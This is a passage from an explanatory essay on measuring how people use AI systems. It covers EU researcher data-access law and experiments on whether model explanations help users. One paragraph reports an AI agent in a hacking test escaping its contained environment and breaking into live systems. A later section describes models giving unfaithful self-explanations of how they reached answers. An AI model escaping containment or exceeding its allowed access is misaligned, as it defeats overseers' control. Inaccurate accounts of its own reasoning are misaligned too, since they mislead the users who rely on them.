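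The tool has other biases towards finding harm. Anthropic instructs Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, because the company would rather flag some innocent conversations than miss dangerous ones. Claude also tends to use severe language, and may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice".

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1 per cent of 250,000 conversations contain a certain harm, and Claude flags all 2,500 of them but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. That adds 12,375 false positives, so the study would report a rate of about 6 per cent, six times the true rate. A researcher who could read 200 of the flagged conversations would see the problem in an afternoon. Anthropic advises against using clusters to estimate how common harms are.

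The pilot also left out everyone who uses Claude through a Team or Enterprise plan or through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Its results on professional guidance therefore cover only people with personal accounts. METR's data were narrower still, because they came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

### Following an agent across separate requests

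A chat conversation reaches the company that runs the model as a whole, but an agent's work can reach it in pieces. Suppose a firm builds an agent that books business trips. To arrange one trip, the agent might send 200 API requests, each for a small task such as reading an email, comparing two flights, filling in a form or checking a receipt. It might also hand some steps to helper agents, or send the easy ones to another company's cheaper model. Each request looks like routine clerical work, and none of them shows whether the traveller ended up on the right flight.

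Random sampling works well for conversations, but it breaks the job up further. If the company samples 1 request in 1,000, fewer than 2 per cent of trips will have two or more of their 200 requests in the sample. If the company counts requests, one trip will weigh as much as 200 single questions from 200 people.

The company would have to link the requests before it took the sample. That is straightforward if the agent's program labels every request in a job with the same number, but the company may have only an account that many jobs share. Public data show how difficult linking can be. WildChat identifies people only by scrambled internet addresses, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tried to use these to follow individuals over time. The researchers discarded 3,099 addresses that probably belonged to shared networks, along with their 677,000 conversations. The remaining addresses averaged fewer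 than 1.4 conversations each, and the researchers treat their results about individual users with caution.

Better linking also weakens the privacy protection. Two hundred connected requests reveal much more about a traveller than any one of them. Anthropic's risk assessment relies partly on each study drawing a new random sample, so that nobody can trace a person from one study to the next. The company says it would have to reconsider that assessment if it supported research that followed the same users over time.

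Sometimes an organization other than the AI company has the most complete record of what a system did. During a test of hacking skills at OpenAI, an agent escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and broke into live systems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, according to MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), a digest of news and research. The agent had repeatedly rebuilt its tools in short-lived environments, so no single session contained a full record of its actions.

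### The AI Observatory's objection

Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent graduate of the MIT Media Lab, object that the public has to take the companies' word for all this. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," Reuel told the journalist Eileen Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. They lead the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing datasets of conversations that people had agreed to share. The combined data covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models from 2023 to 2025.

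When Anthropic launched its Economic Index in 2025, Deep Ganguli, who leads its societal impacts team, told Axios that the company had kept "only conversations that are actually about work" (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025). The Observatory's best-known finding comes from applying the same filtering method to its own collection. According to MINT Research, the method would exclude 48 per cent of the conversations, and the excluded ones were more sensitive. Health or relationships came up in 44.2 per cent of them, compared with 31.2 per cent in Anthropic's analysis, and sexual content in 16.7 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent.

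The 48 per cent figure is for the Observatory's collection, which has a different mix of uses from Claude's traffic. The share for Claude may be similar. In a later edition of the index, published in January 2026, Anthropic sorted conversations into personal, educational and work use. MINT Research reports that work made up 46 per cent of consumer conversations, so a filter that kept only work conversations would discard 54 per cent.

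The filter looks less like concealment than it does from the figure alone, because an index of the economy has a reason to select work-related uses, Anthropic said it was doing so, and within a year it was reporting the other uses as well. Anthropic told Guo that its reports answer specific questions from its research teams, and that independent research matters.

Even if that reply is right, the company still decides what to ask, which is the more important part of the objection. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* notes that the AI companies' reports it surveyed do not estimate how much of the use of their systems is political. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that the companies may have counted erotic conversations, which many sources show people have with chatbots, under a broad category such as content creation. The companies could have made both omissions in good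 faith, but readers of the reports cannot correct them because they cannot reclassify the conversations themselves.

### The biases of public conversations

Outsiders can sort public datasets however they like, but those datasets have their own biases. WildChat lets people use a chatbot for free, without an OpenAI account, if they agree to share their conversations. This may attract people who can't get an account, or who would rather not make certain requests from their own. The later data also contain large spikes of automated requests that reuse one template, for example to translate text, so the main analysis in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* stops at September 2024.

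*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead draws on 142,808 conversations that people chose to publish as links on five chatbot services. The collection preserves details that plain text would lose, such as the sources a chatbot cited. But people usually publish conversations they think are worth showing to others, and few would publish one about an illness or an affair. The services are also unevenly represented. In a later release of 129,584 conversations, described in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), 94,086 came from ChatGPT and only 911 from Claude.

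*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) applies the Observatory's categories to three of its seven datasets and shows how much the source of the data matters. LMSYS comes from a website where people try out different chatbots, and ShareGPT comes from conversations that users chose to publish. A conversation can fall into several categories.

| Type of request | WildChat | LMSYS | ShareGPT |
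|---|---|---|---|
| Generating content | 77.4% | 57.3% | 79.5% |
| Finding information | 33.5% | 42.0% | 57.8% |
| Analysing information | 35.0% | 33.2% | 53.2% |

A combined figure therefore depends on the share of conversations taken from each dataset. If nine-tenths come from WildChat and the rest from LMSYS, 75 per cent involve generating content. If the proportions are reversed, the figure is 59 per cent.

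The small size of the Observatory's collection is a lesser problem, though it matters more for rare behaviour. If its 24,521 conversations were a random sample of all chatbot use, its percentages would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points, and ten times as many conversations would improve that only to 0.2. The differences between datasets are around 20 points, and collecting more conversations in the same way would not reduce them.

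Data donation avoids some of these biases, because people's full histories include conversations they would never publish. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who also stated their age and gender. Personal use made up 55 to 64 per cent in every country, and coursework was about as common as work, so work made up at most about a fifth, compared with 27 per cent by the end of OpenAI's study. The countries and dates differ, but this is the kind of independent check that Reuel finds missing, and it broadly supports OpenAI's finding on how much use is for work.

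Donated datasets can now be large, too. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a panel of 73,852 people in the United States, who shared them for a year. This is more than ten times as many conversations as any group had in Anthropic's pilot, and the records follow the same people from month to month. About one conversation in ten was mainly about health. However, the panel members were volunteers, and people with the most to hide may not have taken part.

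A company could measure that bias directly. The Observatory has published its categories and the code for applying them, so Anthropic or OpenAI could run that code on a random sample of its own traffic and publish the totals beside the Observatory's. Any large difference would show which uses the volunteers leave out. Anthropic has analysed its data three times to answer outsiders' questions, but it chose the outsiders, and it is still deciding whether it can expand the programme.

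## The case for a legal right to data

If Anthropic decides not to expand its pilot, outside researchers will have no grounds to object, because the company never owed them any data. Advocates of a legal right to data argue that every voluntary arrangement has this weakness. Companies can also withdraw access they have already granted, as two of the largest social media companies have done.

### How researchers lost their access

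Twitter let academics collect posts for free through an API until 2023. In 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing gap since then between the demand for independent evidence about platforms and researchers' ability to produce it. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) adds that X (formerly Twitter) now charges high fees for its API, and that TikTok's research API is buggy and incomplete.

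Researchers had never had equal access to data. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling, in *Open Sesame?* (2026), recall that researchers often needed a contact inside a company, money to buy posts from data brokers, or a colleague who could write a program to copy posts from web pages (scraping). When companies worked with academics, the companies always had more power. Even the large studies of the 2020 US election that Meta ran with outside academics depended on Meta's consent.

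Losing access to data is especially damaging to research on feedback loops, which needs records covering months or years. A researcher who measured how rumours spread on Twitter in 2022 could not have repeated the measurement in 2024, and colleagues who doubted her original results could no longer have collected the posts to check them. Dependence on a company may also affect what researchers publish, since those who hope for more data have a reason to soften their criticism of the company.

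A legislature can also repeal a legal right to data, but it has to do so in public and by a vote, whereas Twitter restricted access to its data just by changing its terms.

### What Article 40 covers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large". These reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and include X, TikTok, Instagram, Amazon and Wikipedia. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two routes to the data, known by their paragraph numbers.

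| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Politicians' posts | Which posts each user saw |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Researchers at a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
| Time limit | "Without undue delay" | 80 working days, with extensions |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask for no more than they need. To obtain non-public data, they must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. They can live outside the EU, but they must be studying a "systemic risk" within it. The Act lists four groups of these risks:

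- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination
- harm to public debate, elections or public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being.

The list is broad, but it doesn't cover every question about people and machines. Someone studying whether a music service narrows its listeners' taste, for example, might struggle to show a risk to European society. Bertaglia, Annabell and colleagues warn in *The Great Data Standoff* that the legal meaning of "systemic risk" is still very uncertain.

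### From application to data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), usually called the delegated act, sets out the detailed procedure for requesting non-public data. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, a regulator that supervises the Digital Services Act there and handles the applications.

1. The researcher applies through an online portal, either to the coordinator in her own country or to the one in the country where the platform has its EU base.
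2. If she applies at home, that coordinator passes the application on with an initial assessment.
3. The coordinator in the platform's country decides. If it approves the application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and the conditions of access.
4. The platform provides the data or asks the coordinator to amend the request.
5. When the platform gives access, it also supplies documentation, such as explanations of each variable and logs of changes.

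Most platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so most decisions fall to the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. It was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

A platform cannot simply refuse a reasoned request. It can ask for the request to be amended if it does not have the data, or if sharing the data would endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. Klinger and colleagues point out that it must then propose an alternative. It can also ask for mediation, but the coordinator makes the final decision.

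The delegated act's examples of what researchers can request include the content each user saw, how each user responded, and the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations. These would supply two of the three records that Pedreschi and colleagues want for studying feedback loops: what the system showed people and how they reacted. The examples do not mention the third, which is when each retraining happened and what data it used. However, the Commission did not intend the list to be complete, and the logs of changes might contain some of this information.

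Researchers can also ask for the results of A/B tests, the randomised experiments in which a company gives different users different versions of a feature. This could be the most valuable item on the list, because it would give outsiders causal evidence that the companies already have. But the right covers only existing data, so if a platform has never tested whether its feed makes people angrier, a researcher cannot use Article 40 to make it run the experiment.

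### Decisions on non-public data

The right to non-public data was due to take effect in February 2024. The Commission did not adopt the delegated act until July 2025, and it came into force on 29 October 2025, 20 months late.

Goanta and Iamnitchi applied to the Dutch coordinator on the day the portal opened. They and a colleague wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams may have helped candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The coordinator passed the request to Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which refused it on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time periods it wanted, or shown that it could keep the data secure. It also had not proved that its members were eligible researchers, though they worked full-time at two universities, because the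 documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They wrote the application like a research grant application, when they should have treated it as a legal procedure and involved their universities' lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. They also applied before the regulators issued much of their guidance.

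On 19 May 2026, the European Commission and the coordinators met the platforms to prepare for the first reasoned requests. By then researchers had submitted 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, recorded that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in September that the coordinators had still not approved any. That was nearly eleven months after the rules came into force, and no vetted researcher had obtained data.

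### Decisions on public data

Researchers have had more success with public data, but their chances depend heavily on the platform. TikTok accepted 34 per cent of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76 per cent in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's acceptance rate rose from 33 to 61 per cent. The Commission found that X accepted only 4.7 per cent, and fined it €120 million in December 2025, partly for this reason.

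Approval doesn't guarantee useful data. *Assessing the Operation of EU Social Media Data Access Mechanisms* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a talk by researchers who track applications. They said that data from the platforms had repeatedly turned out to be incomplete and unreliable when other researchers compared it with posts they had scraped themselves. Some platforms also impose terms that seem designed to prevent the research. Tech Policy Press' *In Critical Condition* reports that X forbids "monitoring [of] sensitive events", which could be read to include an election.

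Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit organisation in Berlin, asked X for public data so that it could look for coordinated manipulation around Hungary's election on 12 April 2026. X refused, and the organisation sued. On 17 February, a Berlin appeal court ordered X to provide the data through its API until the end of June, without a quota. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains why the ruling matters beyond this election. The court held that the right to public data belongs to researchers themselves, so they do not have to wait for the Commission to act. It also let them sue where they work instead of in Ireland, where X is registered and lawsuits are expensive. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering work for the two organisations that brought the case, so they have an interest in presenting it as a landmark.

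The ruling recognised the right only in an interim order, and other German courts are free to disagree. The same organisation had lost a similar case about a German election because it waited too long to sue. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the EU's courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the Act against platforms.

After the ruling, Elon Musk replied that X was already publishing its algorithm and that he did not know what else the researchers could need, MyJoyOnline reported. The organisation wanted to know how many people the posts about Hungary reached and how they responded. X's published code does not contain this data, which is in the records of the running system.

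### ChatGPT as a search engine

Article 40 first applied to social media, online shops and conventional search engines, but it will soon apply to a chatbot too. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra obligations, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks, paying for independent audits and giving researchers access to data.

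The Act has no category for chatbots. The Commission could treat ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web and 159.1 million people a month in the EU use it to do so, three and a half times the threshold. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the other available label, "platform", would have misleadingly implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content, because platforms are generally not liable for content that their users upload.

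Even with the label, it is disputed whether the Act covers conversations in which ChatGPT does not search. Stan gives the example of a user asking about a local election. The Act should cover an answer that names the candidates, but it may not cover a discussion about which of them to vote for. The chatbot could probably influence the user more in that discussion.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the obligations could reach further. The Act requires a company to assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and they see a case for counting the chat function as one of these. If they are right, vetted researchers could also request data about ordinary conversations, because Article 40 covers research on the same risks. But they note a precedent against this reading, in which the Commission designated Snapchat for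 its social network and not for its private messages.

A strict division would be awkward for research. In one conversation, a user can ask who the candidates are, read an answer based on a web search, and then ask which one would suit her. A researcher who received only the first exchange would know which websites ChatGPT had cited but not what advice it then gave. The route for public data will not help much either, because most conversations with a chatbot are private.

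### The United Kingdom and the United States

Neither the UK nor the US has a comparable right in operation. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the government powers to set up a scheme for research into online safety, but ministers have not yet done so. A publicly funded taskforce, whose research team includes Boutopoulou, studied how such a scheme might work. The taskforce recommends an independent body that would obtain data from platforms and pass it to researchers. Because this body would take years to set up, the taskforce also wants clearer rules on scraping and easier data donation in the meantime.

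In the US, senators from both parties have reintroduced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, but Congress has not passed it. American researchers can apply for data under the EU's law, but only to study risks in the EU. They could use the law to investigate how a feed algorithm works in general, but not what the algorithm did during an American election.

Parts of the American government are hostile to the EU's approach. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that a committee of the House of Representatives published the names of European disinformation researchers, and that the US has imposed sanctions on some people and organisations involved in enforcing the Act. A legal right to data may be less useful to researchers who fear being targeted for using it.

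### Privacy and trade secrets

A record of everything a person saw on TikTok could reveal that she is pregnant, depressed or looking for a new job. She agreed to share that record with TikTok, but not with a university. Platforms raised this concern while the EU was drafting its rules, and said researchers would be careless with such data. An academic at Cambridge University had already collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz, and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained it. Klinger and colleagues, who strongly support the new right, admit that researchers often handled data sloppily.

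Weller replied in her talk that the same platforms regularly sell these data. That exposes a double standard, but it would not reassure the woman on TikTok, who may object to both the sales and the research access. The safeguards in the delegated act are a better answer. Applicants have to explain the legal basis for using personal data and show that they have assessed the risks. The coordinator can consult the data protection authorities and can require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, a computer system where they can analyse the data without receiving a copy.

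Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that if these safeguards let only the approved team use the data, other researchers cannot check its results in the usual way. They suggest that the most sensitive studies may need new forms of peer review. Coordinators could also let a second team repeat the analysis in the same secure environment, though that team would presumably have to apply separately.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. If outsiders learned how TikTok weighs each signal, rivals could copy its feed and spammers could exploit it. Under the delegated act, commercial interests can change how researchers get access but do not automatically justify refusing it. A platform might let researchers study its ranking weights inside a secure environment and publish the effects of those weights without the numbers. No one yet knows whether this compromise works in practice, because by September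 2026 the coordinators had not approved a request that a platform could dispute on these grounds.

### Delay

Eighty working days is about four months, and that covers only the coordinator's decision. The application takes time to prepare, and the platform can then ask for changes and mediation. A researcher who applied on the first day to study Hungary's election would have waited until mid-February for a decision, less than two months before the vote. Meanwhile, the platform could have replaced the algorithm she wanted to study.

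Funding can add to the delay. Applicants have to disclose how they will pay for the project, and Klinger and colleagues take this to mean that applicants need the money before they apply. But funders usually want to know that researchers can get the data before committing money. This may be less of a problem in practice, because the delegated act allows applicants to list funding that is still under evaluation.

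Researchers also have to request specific data without knowing what a platform holds. The delegated act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Bruns recorded Weller's complaint that these were still superficial. A researcher who requests the wrong data then loses another four months. Applicants can request data that the catalogues leave out, but this helps only those who can guess that it exists.

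Supporters reply that a new procedure's first year doesn't reliably show how well it will work later. Researchers now have guidance that Goanta and Iamnitchi lacked, and TikTok's and YouTube's acceptance rates for public data rose sharply within a year. If TikTok has kept its records, a team that obtains them in 2027 could still find out what Romanian voters saw in 2024. That would be too late to protect that election, but the findings could help regulators before the next one. Researchers will still have to rely on public data, scraping and volunteers for problems that need attention within days.

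### Seeing a system and changing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society, question whether transparency can do what its advocates hope. In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), they argue that people can see a system without understanding it, and understand it without being able to change it. They describe ten limits of transparency. For example, a company can hide what matters in a mass of disclosures, and a system can change so often that any disclosure describes only one moment. They conclude that holding a system to account means examining how its code, users and institutions work together, not just looking inside the algorithm.

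Ananny and Crawford's criticism applies well to X's code releases, which show the public a formula but not its effects. Article 40 avoids some of this problem because it gives specialists selected data to study a particular question. Records of what people saw and did also cover the relationship between the system and its users, which is close to what Ananny and Crawford recommend.

Even complete records can leave causes in doubt, as with the jazz album that came out in the same month as a new model. If people who watched more dieting videos on TikTok later searched for ways to skip meals, TikTok may have been showing the videos to people who were already at risk.

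The argument about power is harder to answer. A vetted researcher who finds that a feed is harming children can publish this, but only the Commission can order a very large platform to change, or fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission can be slow. It told X in July 2024 that the company appeared to be denying researchers public data, but did not fine it until 17 months later. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* calls for more confidence that regulators will act on what researchers find.

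AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, has seen how hard it can be to tell whether outside pressure works. In September 2025 it found that AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor months after he had left office. It joined a complaint to the German coordinator, and soon afterwards the summaries appeared less often for political searches. AlgorithmWatch could not tell from the search results whether Google was responding to the complaint or had its own reasons. It has since used Article 40 to request internal data on a different question, whether people who read the summaries still visit the websites below them.

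## Do explanations help people predict and correct a model?

A judge who has the three CORELS rules can work out what they predict for any defendant, but she might still fail to notice when a prediction is wrong, and her decisions might be no better than those she would have made alone. An explanation can therefore help people predict a model's output without helping them rely on it only when it is right, or making the person and model more accurate together. Advocates of opening the model need to show more than better prediction, because a user who foresees a mistake and accepts it anyway is no better off.

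### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers use the word simulatability for how well people can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested it in four experiments with 3,800 people and a model that estimated apartment prices in New York. Some participants saw a version that used two facts about each apartment, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group saw the formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. The shorter formula had this form:

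predicted price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + fixed amount × square feet

Both versions gave the same predictions for almost every apartment in the test, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, while those who saw the long one did worse than people who saw no formula at all. This supports Rudin's case for very simple models, but it also suggests that "readable" models soon stop being useful as they grow.

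A language model can't be summarised in a short formula, so people usually rely on explanations that the model writes itself. These may not reflect how it produced the answer. Anthropic's model, for example, said it had added two numbers by carrying the one when it had used a different method. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions. Seeing GPT-4's explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also covered the new question, but misled people when they included a plausible detail that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

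Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, got a more favourable result, though with other models making the predictions. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two facts. The researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

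gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent, the gain is 0.2. The gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the 18 models. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This is good evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks.

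However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one invented dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it was avoiding active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

The benefit may also be smaller for open-ended questions. *Would this change your answer? (2026)* examined odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts and found that the models' ordinary explanations did not improve predictions. After training to explain themselves, the models made confident, specific claims about what would have changed their answers, but these claims were often wrong and made strong predictors less accurate.

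Using models as predictors is inexpensive, but it does not settle whether explanations help people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model used in place of a person can make predictions without using the explanation. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations helped the model predictors much more than they helped the volunteers. The models' predictions also matched the volunteers' only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

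### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ended their first experiment with an apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms without adjusting for the unusual combination, so its estimate was far too high. The formula made this mistake easy to trace, but people who could see the formula stayed closer to the bad estimate than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high.

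The researchers suspected that the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who saw the formula also corrected the model better when they had estimated the prices themselves before seeing it.

Explanations can also persuade people to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), 1,626 people judged beer and book reviews or answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for the law questions it was a written argument. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when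 it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Two experiments have since measured both effects for language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult two-choice questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. They varied whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that few of them could solve, along with answers, half of which were wrong.

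| Study | Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| | Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| | Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| | Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| | Model's written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| | Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
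| | Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In both studies, explanations that gave reasons only for the model's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Such explanations make users more predictable in one sense, since more of them follow the model's suggestions, but they also lead more of them to make the same mistakes.

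In Palod and colleagues' study, written reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This is more favourable than their conclusion that written reasoning is persuasive without being informative. They found arguments on both sides the most useful. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a pilot study, where highlighting the evidence for both verdicts led to less misplaced trust than highlighting it for one. But each of Palod's groups had only 25 people, who made about 100 judgements of wrong answers between them, so chance alone could easily produce the seven-point drop in the last row.

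Participants were also poor at judging which explanations were informative about the model. In 83 per cent of cases, they said the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though it was written after the answer. They said this in 56.5 per cent of cases about the written reasoning, which the model produced while working out its answer.

People notice some faults in a model's explanations much more easily than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to check a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in an illustrated scene was acceptable. People reported an error in 69 per cent of explanations with a planted contradiction and 66 per cent of those with an invented detail, but only 39 per cent of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 per cent of sound explanations. Missing steps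 were also the most common fault in the models' unedited reasoning. Confident wording made people less likely to find errors, and people mostly trusted the reasoning when they agreed with its verdict.

### Whether the combination beats its parts

Early studies often reported that explanations made people more accurate, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone identified fake hotel reviews correctly 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI 87.0 per cent, and people using the AI 74.6 per cent. Explanations had brought people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone was still more accurate. When Bansal and colleagues used an AI about as accurate as their participants, people using it were more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve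 accuracy over showing only the AI's confidence.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same pattern in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare tasks with different scores, they used a measure called Hedges' g, which is roughly

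g = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, a clear improvement, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two was better alone. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people were right about 81 per cent of bird pictures and the AI about 73 per cent, and together they got 90 per cent right. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but the combination scored 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people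 who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference, and they advised researchers to give that question less attention.

In the next analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), explanations went with a larger improvement over people alone, which complicates this advice. They used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar to before. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers call the finding about explanations exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and because they did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

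Even if explanations caused the improvement, people may not have become better at spotting errors. If Theta answered 90 per cent of questions correctly and people accepted its answers at the rates in the table, they would get 63 per cent right without explanations and 72 per cent with them, mostly because they would accept more answers, both correct and incorrect. They would get 90 per cent right if they accepted every answer without reading it.

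### When checking is cheap

Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, though its explanation put the populations at about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Almost any reader could have caught the error by noticing that 213 is about half of 430. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People accepted those answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plan the contradictions, so differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

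*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people weigh the effort of doing a task themselves, or of checking the AI, against accepting its answer, which takes no effort. An explanation should therefore reduce misplaced trust when the task is hard and the explanation makes checking much easier. Two experiments, with 340 and 286 people, varied how much effort it took to understand and use the explanation. The less effort it took, the more the explanation reduced people's reliance on the AI's wrong answers.

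The theory also suggests why explanations help people so little with exam problems. Finding the mistake in a page of physics takes nearly as much work as solving the problem, and someone who could find it would have little need for the AI.

Sources can make answers easier to check. In Kim's experiment, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers by ten points when there was no explanation, but adding an explanation reversed most of that reduction. People clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases that offered one, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked on any.

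In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) saw people similarly substitute an AI's explanations for evidence. They asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims, with two evidence documents one click away. Participants found the evidence more useful than anything else on the screen, but they used it less often when the AI also explained its verdict in words.

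Page layout can also change how much effort checking takes. In *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026), 372 people wrote short essays with a chatbot that cited its sources. As the number of citations in the answers increased, people who saw each source beside the sentence that cited it showed better critical thinking than people who had to open a list, hover over a link or scroll to the end. Software scored the essays, so the result depends on how well it measures critical thinking.

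These aids give the user something outside the model to compare the answer with, rather than a description of how the model works, so they can be useful even if the model's explanation of itself is false.

### Asking for reasons

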